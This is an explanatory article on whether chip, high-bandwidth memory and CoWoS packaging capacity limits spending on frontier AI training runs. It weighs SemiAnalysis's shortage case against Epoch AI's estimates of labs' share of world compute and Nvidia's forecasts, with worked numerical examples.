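# Do chip and memory factories limit spending on frontier AI training?

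## What an AI chip is made of and how its supply bears on a training budget

AI companies train their most capable models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Each chip needs three inputs that very few factories can make: an advanced logic die, which does the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the die with data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Analysts disagree about whether the capacity of those factories limits what a company can spend on its largest training run between now and 2030.

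The case that chip and memory factories limit spending on frontier AI training comes mainly from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the chip industry. In its *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argue that the biggest cloud companies would invest even more if there were enough capacity for making advanced logic and memory. Others expect supply to grow with demand and see room for larger training runs in the meantime. Their best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

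### From wafer to data centre

A chip begins on a logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across on which a factory prints dozens of copies of the part that computes, called dies. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic. The leading AI chips use its 5 nm and 3 nm processes. A finished wafer costs roughly $17,500 to $20,000, but typically only 50–85% of its dies pass testing, and the large dies that AI chips need fail more often than small ones.

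SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. The amount per chip has grown from 80 GB in Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, to 288 GB in its more recent B300.

TSMC then joins logic and memory in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI notes in its account of how it counts components that when a package fails, the attached die and memory are lost too, so each point of packaging yield saves logic dies and memory as well as packaging.

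The order of these steps affects how fast supply can respond. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before, with the memory already bought by then. (Its dataset on chip components uses about ten weeks for logic, counting from the completed wafer.) After packaging, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the products, and a cloud company installs the servers in a data centre. Installation used to add about three months at CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, but by late 2025 CoreWeave said it took weeks. With a three-month installation, the logic die for a chip that goes into use in December is made in May or June. Buyers have to commit even earlier. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia reported that it has at times faced lead times of more than 12 months and has paid premiums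 and deposits to secure future supply.

No input can stand in for another, so the scarcest one sets the output of the whole chain:

chips = the smallest of

- logic wafers × chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield
- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip × packaging yield

In an invented example, a chip designer has 100,000 logic wafers with 60 dies each, and each chip uses one die. If 70% of the dies work and 95% of packages survive, the logic is enough for about 4 million chips. The designer has enough memory for 3.5 million. But it has only 200,000 CoWoS packaging wafers, at 16 packages each, which are enough for about 3 million chips after the same packaging losses. Packaging therefore limits output to 3 million chips and leaves some 24,000 logic wafers idle. More logic wafers would not raise output. A fifth more packaging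 would raise it only to 3.5 million chips, because memory would then run out.

Real supply chains show the same dependence, but suppliers anticipate it. Chiam and colleagues observe that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the 3 nm wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without dies to package would earn nothing. Spare capacity in one input is therefore weak evidence of how far that input could expand if the others did. Nvidia acknowledged in its *2026 Annual Report* that missing components have already impeded sales of some products, and that a constraint on any single part of a data centre can reduce its revenue more broadly.

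The scarce inputs also cost little compared with the construction that depends on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 component bill of the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) at $52 billion. Memory accounted for about $31.5 billion, packaging for $8.3 billion, logic for $7 billion and minor parts for the rest. Epoch AI notes that the bill excludes networking, cooling, power equipment and buildings. It also excludes the designers' profit margins, because it counts what a chip costs to make. A shortfall in an input worth a few billion dollars can hold up construction worth hundreds of billions, so buyers have a strong reason to overpay for that input.

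### Units

Factory capacity is measured in wafers per month. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but the industry reports that Epoch AI relies on put it at 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers per month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later. These figures can't be meaningfully added to counts of logic wafers, because a CoWoS wafer holds finished packages and a logic wafer holds bare dies.

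Chips differ so much in speed that computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides every other chip's rated speed by that figure. One of the processors in Nvidia's GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one. The unit doesn't measure memory or networking, so two fleets of chips with the same total can perform differently.

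A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, which depends on how many chips the developer used, how fast they ran and for how long.

Data centres are measured in gigawatts (GW) of electric power. Companies disclose power more often than any other measure, but it is only a rough guide to computing capacity. By Epoch's figures for watts per chip, a gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100-equivalents in H100 servers, or about 1.2 million in GB200 servers.

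OpenAI offers the clearest case for converting power capacity into a number of chips. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave its capacity in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year held the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, allowing for a delay before installation. It split the added power among the chip types, divided each portion by the watts that type draws once installed, and summed the results as H100-equivalents. This gave about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Each H100-equivalent therefore used about 1,100 watts, less than a real H100 needs, because much of the fleet was newer and more efficient. A separate estimate, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the going price of a chip-hour,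 gave 1.64 million. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is reassuring. Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold while its computing power grew about 17-fold, so growth in gigawatts can greatly understate growth in computing power.

### Three meanings of "spending on AI"

Arguments about whether AI companies can spend more often slide between three sums that differ by orders of magnitude.

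World AI capital expenditure (capex) is the largest spending total. It is money spent on long-lived assets, here chips, data centres and the equipment inside them. Most of it comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta that own very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI expected the total to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

A frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models, pays for compute every year. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so most of their compute spending is rent. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A hyperscaler buys a chip once and recovers the cost over several years of rent, so simply adding labs' rent to world capex counts the same chip twice.

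The cost of one final training run, the run that produces a released model, is much smaller still. A lab also pays for inference, the work of answering users, which took roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Research and development took the other half. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other research rather than final runs. If that pattern held in 2025, all of OpenAI's final runs that year cost less than about $4 billion. Capex can therefore reach a trillion dollars while a training run costs a few billion, and a limit on capex need not limit training runs for some time.

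### From the world's chips to one run

The link between factories and a training run is a short multiplication:

chips available to a run = world stock × the lab's share of it × the share of the lab's chips given to the run

As an invented example, suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, and one lab uses 10% of them and gives a quarter of its chips to a single run. The run has 500,000 chips. Over 100 days it uses 1.2 billion chip-hours, which cost $2.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour. At their full rated speed, the chips would perform about 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No run sustains the full rate, and at 30% of it the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

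The stock in the example is realistic. Epoch AI estimated that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. The 25% is a guess, and probably a high one for that date, because the imagined run would have needed slightly more chips than the largest AI data centre tracked by Epoch AI, which held about 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025.

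Factories affect only the first term. A lab can double the size of a run without any extra wafers by doubling its share of the world's chips or the share of its fleet it gives to that run. It can also train for longer. All three options have limits. In the example, increasing the two shares could in principle make the run 40 times larger, but only if one lab took every AI chip in the world and stopped serving customers, so the practical limit is far lower.

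The first term is also a stock that factories add to each year. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, which implies that factories added about 13 million H100-equivalents. If output had stayed at that level, the stock would still have grown by about two-thirds in 2026. A factory limit would therefore first slow the growth in the size of the largest training runs rather than halt it.

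The cost of a training run is the number of chips × hours × the price of a chip-hour. A shortage pushes this cost down by limiting the number of chips and up by raising the price of each chip-hour. If the price rises from $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run in the example costs $3.6 billion, 50% more for the same amount of computing.

Prices have moved by about that much. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By September, the trading platform Ornn was quoting $3.28 for cloud rental, up from $2.69 a month earlier, 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Ornn's price is a different and more volatile measure, so the two can't be treated as one series, but both rose even though the chip was already several years old. Such increases raise labs' costs only gradually. SemiAnalysis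 reports that labs lease much of their capacity for four or five years at a time, so they keep paying older prices for the older part of their fleets.

A limit on factories caps the quantity of computing, but it caps spending only if buyers refuse to pay more. Rising bills at the AI labs cannot settle the dispute by themselves, because both sides would predict them. A lab's bill rises whether it buys more chips at a steady price or the same number at a higher price. If a lab's budget is fixed, a higher price reduces the computing it can buy. With $2.4 billion, a 100-day run shrinks from 500,000 chips to about 333,000 when the price rises from $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

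## The case that factories are the limit

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that buyers had the money for more chips than the factories could make. Analysts had roughly doubled their forecasts of Google's capex for the year, and every small cloud company that SemiAnalysis asked for a small cluster had already sold out. Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February alone, and they argue that it would have added more if it had had more computing power.

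The labs also had cash. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 2–2.5 GW of compute. His interviewer pointed out that OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion, while a gigawatt rented for $10–13 billion a year. At those prices, OpenAI's new money alone would have paid for at least 8 GW for a year.

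Earlier, finance and caution had held the labs back. Patel recalled about four months in which suppliers turned OpenAI away because they doubted it could pay, and he faulted Anthropic for deliberately buying less computing power than it could have. By the time both constraints had eased, the factories had little capacity left to sell.

### Who takes the factories' output

Epoch AI estimated that the four leading US AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It inferred that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

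Each share is the designers' use of an input divided by the world's supply of it. Epoch AI estimated use by multiplying the number of chips each designer sold by the parts each chip needs, allowing for dies and packages that fail. It worked out the number sold mainly from revenue. It then added the parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories and shifted everything earlier by the number of weeks between making a part and selling the chip.

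Epoch AI estimated the supply of each input from a different source, according to its *Methodology*. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by an estimated price per wafer. For packaging, it interpolated linearly between year-end capacity figures from the industry press. For HBM, it used suppliers' revenues and market shares, checked against Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. In 2025, Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS packaging wafers out of a supply of roughly 640,000, or 59%.

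The least certain numbers are those that companies don't publish, such as yields and the contents of inventories. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI had to guess how much of it was AI chips and how nearly finished they were. It assigned most of these parts to the last quarter of 2025, so the HBM share for that quarter, 97%, is especially uncertain. It had no inventory data for Google and Amazon and probably understates their use. Other analysts' figures are close to Epoch AI's. JPMorgan, for example, put Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000. This agreement gives the estimates some support, though both may rely on the same industry reports.

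Epoch AI's newer chip-components explorer gives a lower packaging share, about 87% for 2025 as a whole, partly because it covers a different period. The first analysis followed the parts inside chips sold in 2025, so it covered a period that began in late 2024, when packaging was tightest, and ended before the end of 2025. The explorer counts calendar quarters. It shows the four designers using 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, then 83–86% in each later quarter, because TSMC added capacity faster than they filled it. Epoch AI rounds this later level to 80–85%.

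None of these percentages proves a shortage. Epoch AI measures the designers' share of HBM sales, and almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so the designers would take about nine-tenths of it even in a glut. US export controls also raised their share, regardless of scarcity. China was a large buyer until the controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there that month. The CoWoS figure is better evidence because it compares use with capacity, so idle lines would lower it. But Epoch AI warns that the remainder includes both idle lines and capacity used by buyers it does not track.

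Phones, PCs and networking chips kept logic production lines busy, and AI chip designers could get more wafers mainly by outbidding other customers. AI's low share of logic production doesn't prove that factories had spare capacity either, so the argument rests on order books and prices.

### Packaging

Chip packaging ran short first. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeatedly said the company's CoWoS packaging was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, and TSMC responded by roughly doubling capacity in 2025.

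Estimates of TSMC's later CoWoS output have risen. Epoch AI estimates 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 120,000–140,000, citing a Taiwanese newspaper's report of investors' estimates. For 2027, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000.

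| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 (Epoch AI) | 90,000–110,000 |
| 2026 (TrendForce) | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (Chen) | at least 200,000 |

Other packaging companies could add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to estimates relayed by TrendForce. There are building plans for 2028 but no comparable wafer count. TSMC is building 13 logic and packaging plants in Taiwan over several years and has promised more of both in Arizona.

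In June 2026, the same investors estimated the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to shrink to about 10% by the end of the year. A month later, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei called packaging "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The trade paper DIGITIMES reported his assessment in Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

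The two accounts are compatible. A 20% gap in summer is a severe shortage, and even a 10% gap leaves some buyers without chips. Wei had also been asked about competition from Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, which gave him a reason to stress how full his own lines were. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that shortages persisted into the third quarter.

Wei's answer is harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis, where Chiam and colleagues had judged in March that packaging was easing and that logic had become the dominant limit. Wei said he welcomed Intel's packaging because it would help TSMC sell more logic wafers, which makes sense only if packaging was still holding some customers back and the bottleneck had not fully shifted to logic. One possible explanation is that TSMC got more N3 wafers out of its factories than it had planned packaging for.

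### Memory

HBM became the tightest input during 2025, and making it uses a lot of DRAM factory capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Part of the reason is that an HBM die needs room for vertical connections to the dies above and below it and for a much wider data interface. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer in a 12-layer stack can spoil the other eleven. If each layer had a 98% chance of success, only about 78% of stacks would work.

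The ratio approaches four with HBM4, the generation that chip designers began adopting in 2026. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as its predecessor, and Nvidia wants each to run at about 11 gigabits per second, a speed that memory makers struggle to reach at acceptable yields. Nvidia's Rubin chips also carry 50% more HBM than the first chips of the previous generation, Blackwell. With 50% more memory per chip and four units of wafer per bit instead of three, each Rubin chip needs about twice as much DRAM wafer capacity, so memory makers could double the capacity they devote to HBM and still supply no more chips than before.

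The four designers spent $31.5 billion on HBM in 2025, up from $12.1 billion in 2024, and HBM's share of their component costs rose from 55% to 60%. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of that share rise from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. The increase in spending could be due entirely to chips having more memory.

The order books are stronger evidence. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for 2025 by the second half of the year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI described all three makers as effectively sold out and expected the bottleneck to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV tools inside them. Buyers can easily inflate an order, but they are unlikely to offer to finance a supplier's factory unless they expect a shortage.

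Prices also suggest that factories are the limit. Wei joked in July that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin; TSMC's was 67.7%. Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again.

But high prices have not automatically steered wafers towards AI. The price of ordinary DRAM rose so fast that its profit margin caught up with that of HBM, which memory makers sell under contracts agreed earlier, so they lost their usual reason to switch wafers to HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect chip designers will have to pay more for HBM in 2027 contracts. Any wafers that switch to HBM as a result will make ordinary DRAM even scarcer.

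Phone and PC buyers bear part of the cost. Rising memory prices make phones more expensive to build. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone demand would fall by a low double-digit percentage in 2026, although manufacturers had planned for slight growth. TSMC also reported that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets.

Weaker consumer sales would free enough memory to meet only part of the demand for HBM. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a 25% cut in consumer shipments would free about 7% of all DRAM. That equals nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits, but the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, enough for about 20–27% of demand. SemiAnalysis's central forecast was a smaller fall of 10–15%, and it believed memory makers had already planned for that. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Each main processor in a Rubin system comes with 1,536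 GB of it, three times as much as in the previous generation.

### Logic

While phones and PCs used most of the advanced logic wafers, AI chip designers could get more by outbidding those customers. That became harder in 2026, when Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their leading chips to TSMC's N3 processes, which AMD had already adopted. The processors and network switches that surround AI chips moved too. SemiAnalysis projects AI's share of N3 output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The 2027 figure is partly due to some phone chips making a planned move to N2, TSMC's newer 2 nm process, but it still means that AI companies would have few other N3 customers left to outbid.

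Chiam and colleagues calculated how many more AI chips could be made in 2026 by moving N3 wafers from phones to AI. They expected phones to use 437,000 of these wafers that year. Moving 5% of them would allow about 100,000 more Rubin chips, or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7. Moving 25% would allow about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v7 volume in the first quarter of 2026 was about 310,000, so 1.5 million is more than a year of output at that rate. But the 700,000 Rubins would also need HBM equal to roughly 5% of the year's total demand, and HBM suppliers had already sold out.

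On the July call, an analyst asked Wei whether demand for 3 nm and newer wafers exceeded supply by 30–50% or by even more. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported that in October he still called it large and could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. However, 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reported from the same call that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

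Customers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, and Wei allows for this. He said in July that each customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC discounts the forecasts it receives and checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. It still found that demand exceeded supply, and these checks make that finding better evidence than a count of orders.

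### Why new factories come slowly

TSMC cannot install more machines because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free floor space that chipmaking equipment needs. Memory makers face the same constraint. Patel estimates that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months. Packaging plants are simpler and quicker to equip, which helps explain how CoWoS capacity could grow almost fivefold in two years.

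TSMC expects its new N3 factories to start production in 2027 and 2028. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) lists one in Tainan, Taiwan, for the first half of 2027, one in Arizona for the third quarter of 2027, a second in Tainan for the first half of 2028 and one in Japan for 2028. TSMC announced the second Tainan factory in October 2026, so it expects to go from announcement to production in about 15 to 20 months, faster than Patel's rule of thumb. In the meantime, it is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work and moving some production steps to other plants. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push N3 output above its rated capacity in late 2026 but still leave demand unmet for about two years.

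Chipmakers were cautious about expanding at first. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Patel attributes such restraint to the industry's memory of booms and busts, and says suppliers kept telling SemiAnalysis that its demand forecasts were too high. Chipmakers also have a financial reason to hold back, because they pay for idle factories for years if they overbuild, whereas much of the harm from a shortage falls on their customers.

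TSMC has since raised its 2026 capex budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, although Wei said that part of the increase reflects higher equipment prices. Such spending will ease the shortage mainly from 2027 onwards, and Patel expects the supply of EUV tools to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029.

TSMC also rations its wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder. Wei told analysts that he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. Patel says TSMC even favours makers of ordinary processors over makers of AI chips in some allocations, because it regards the processor makers' demand as steadier. A buyer therefore cannot count on getting more wafers by offering more money.

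Google's experience is SemiAnalysis's best example. By Patel's account, Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. Demand for Google's own models then jumped, and Google asked TSMC for still more. TSMC replied that it had sold out. It could perhaps find 5–10% more for 2026 and would otherwise work on supply for 2027. Nvidia had secured its share earlier with firm orders.

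Patel said he pieced the story together from data on wafer orders and data-centre contracts, so the 5–10% is his reconstruction, not a documented offer. Google's shortage of TPUs was also larger than its shortage of computing, because it filled some of its data centres with Nvidia chips instead. That left fewer Nvidia chips for everyone else.

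## The case that supply leaves room for larger training runs

TSMC could find Google few extra wafers for 2026, but one year's shortage doesn't determine the size of training runs for the rest of the decade. Those who expect much larger runs make two arguments. First, Nvidia forecasts that the industry will supply far more computing every year until 2030. Second, frontier labs use only a minority of existing chips, so by taking a larger share they can increase their computing faster than factories increase output, for a time.

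### What Huang meant by $3–4 trillion

Nvidia's best-known forecast has had two very different meanings. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (August 2025), chief executive Jensen Huang spoke of a $3–4 trillion "AI infrastructure opportunity" over the next five years. When an analyst asked about the number, he replied that the four largest hyperscalers were already spending $600 billion a year, that five years remained in the decade, and that other companies and countries would spend too. Five years at $600 billion comes to $3 trillion, so he evidently meant a five-year total. The trade site Converge Digest read it that way in *NVIDIA Posts 56% YoY Growth, Sees $3–4 Trillion AI Infrastructure Opportunity*.

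Three months later, on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress used the same numbers for "annual AI infrastructure build" by the end of the decade, which amounts to several times as much money.

Spending since then fits the yearly figure better. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August 2026, Kress said the five largest hyperscalers' capex should reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Those two years alone come to $2.1 trillion. If $3–4 trillion were the five-year total, at most $1.9 trillion would remain for 2028 to 2030, and yearly spending would have to fall by half. To reach $3–4 trillion a year by 2030, it would have to grow 32–45% a year after 2027, which is slower than the 60% or so that Kress expected for 2027 itself. (The comparison is rough, because hyperscalers don't spend all of their capex on AI and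 other companies also build AI data centres.)

Both versions are far above Huang's early-2024 forecast of about $1 trillion over four to five years. Wall Street has also raised its forecasts for the big cloud companies' 2026 capex, which Kress put at roughly $600 billion in November 2025, about $200 billion more than at the start of 2025. Forecasters who expected growth have so far done better than those who doubted it, but some of the increase may reflect higher chip prices.

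### What Nvidia has sold, promised and predicted

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it. The company forecast $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the following quarter. That quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so revenue would rise by 12% in total but only about 4% per week. Nvidia may be forecasting cautiously, since it had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and sold 7% more.

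In August, Nvidia also forecast revenue a full year ahead, which Huang said it had never done before. Kress expected revenue to grow about 70% in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028). She called this a "supply-constrained outlook" and said customers' own forecasts implied it would double. In November she raised the figure to about 75% (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). On 1 December she repeated the 75% forecast and said demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*, 2026).

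Nvidia's managers have changed their account of what limits sales. In August 2025 Huang named power and data-centre construction as the likely lasting limits. A year later Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028, and she described "extreme pricing conditions in memory". Huang still worried about sites, saying buyers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. So Nvidia, whose forecasts best support the optimistic view, agrees with SemiAnalysis that supply is holding back sales, and they differ mainly over how fast supply can grow.

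Revenue growth is also a weaker measure of physical growth than it seems. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data centre at about $25 billion for its Blackwell generation and $40 billion for the next generation, Vera Rubin. If all sales moved from Blackwell to Rubin at those prices, 75% more revenue would equip only about 9% more gigawatts. The real increase should be larger, because Nvidia had already begun shipping Rubin in fiscal 2027, and each gigawatt of Rubin does much more computing. Even so, 75% more revenue does not mean 75% more chips.

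Only some of Nvidia's figures are contracts:

- **Supply.** Nvidia had $390 billion of supply commitments on 25 October, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. Kress told analysts in August that the largest parts fall in the first three years, and Kerravala reports that the agreements run to the end of the decade.
- **Cloud services and sites.** EconoTimes puts these commitments at another $102 billion. They include data-centre leases of about fifteen years, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge*.
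- **Customers' orders.** Every major hyperscaler had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin by August, and Amazon's cloud division had announced plans to install 2 million more Nvidia chips by mid-2028. Nvidia's figure of 12 GW for OpenAI is looser, because it adds planned commitments to existing ones.
- **Expectations.** The 75% growth, the hyperscalers' $1.3 trillion and the $3–4 trillion bind no one.

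The supply commitments are the best evidence that output will grow, since Nvidia will owe suppliers money even if its customers stop buying. But they don't commit customers to buy from Nvidia, and higher memory prices could explain part of the 40% rise in one quarter. Nvidia also has an interest in describing demand for its chips as strong. It has less reason to exaggerate what it can deliver, because investors would punish a missed forecast within months. Its supply forecasts for the next year or two are therefore more credible than its demand forecasts for 2030.

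### How much of the world's compute the labs use

The second argument is that training runs could grow even without new factories. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because it's unclear how long chips take to be switched on after they are sold. If the delay is three months, 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation; if it is six months, about 12 million were. The three labs probably had fewer than 4 million.

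Google's and Meta's shares are harder to estimate because their AI labs share chips with the rest of the company. Together the two companies owned about a third of the world's AI compute. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the remainder also runs products such as recommender systems. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumed each lab had half of its parent's compute. This adds roughly 15 percentage points to the labs' combined share and keeps the total for all five labs under half of the world's AI compute.

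In September, Epoch AI published *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset with separate estimates for each lab. The last column below shows each median divided by 16 million.

| Lab, December 2025 | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
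| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's operating compute. The newer figures therefore support the May estimate, but "under half" depends on chips going into service fairly quickly. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, the five labs had about 51%. The figures also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks could add as much as 5 percentage points.

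Epoch AI thinks the rest of the computing capacity probably goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and recommendations. These users won't simply hand over their chips, and Epoch AI warns that long-term cloud contracts already cover much of this capacity. It claims only that while the headroom exists, the leading labs can grow quickly even if chip production doesn't accelerate.

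### Enlarging a run without buying chips

A lab can also enlarge a training run by moving chips from its other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three developers' spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. For OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about $500 million of $5 billion, or 9.6%. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public.

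Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its total FLOP, assuming a rental price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The results are sensitive to guesses about individual models. One MiniMax video model accounts for about 40% of that company's estimated training cost, and without its video models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size, and all used most of their research computing for work other than final runs.

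If final training runs still took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, when research took about half of the company's total, they used about 5% of its compute that year. A run is concentrated in a few months, so it takes up a larger share of the chips while it lasts. If all of that compute went into one 90-day run, the run occupied about a fifth of OpenAI's chips. Using all the research chips for those 90 days would have made the run 2.5 times larger, and adding the chips that served customers would have made it five times larger.

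A lab that stops experiments for a quarter can do a larger training run now, but its next run will probably be worse, because labs use experiments to learn which training methods work. A lab that takes chips away from serving customers loses revenue, because customers want more than the labs can supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly nearing $45 billion by May. Its compute bill for the second quarter was about $6 billion, or $24 billion a year. On average, each dollar of compute came with almost two dollars of revenue, even though some of that compute went to research. While demand exceeds supply, using a chip-hour for training can cost a lab much more in lost revenue than the chip's rent.

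OpenAI's accounts suggest that competition from customers has slowed the growth of labs' research computing without stopping it. Research fell from more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 to about half in 2025, as customers took a larger share. But the total grew so fast that spending on research computing still rose, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion.

### Outbidding other users

Labs that want to train larger models while also serving more customers have to get chips that would otherwise go to someone else. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the rise in GPU rental prices, which it put at about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

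Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of neighbouring Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic extra capacity equal to about a quarter of what it had in December, without requiring factories to make any more wafers.

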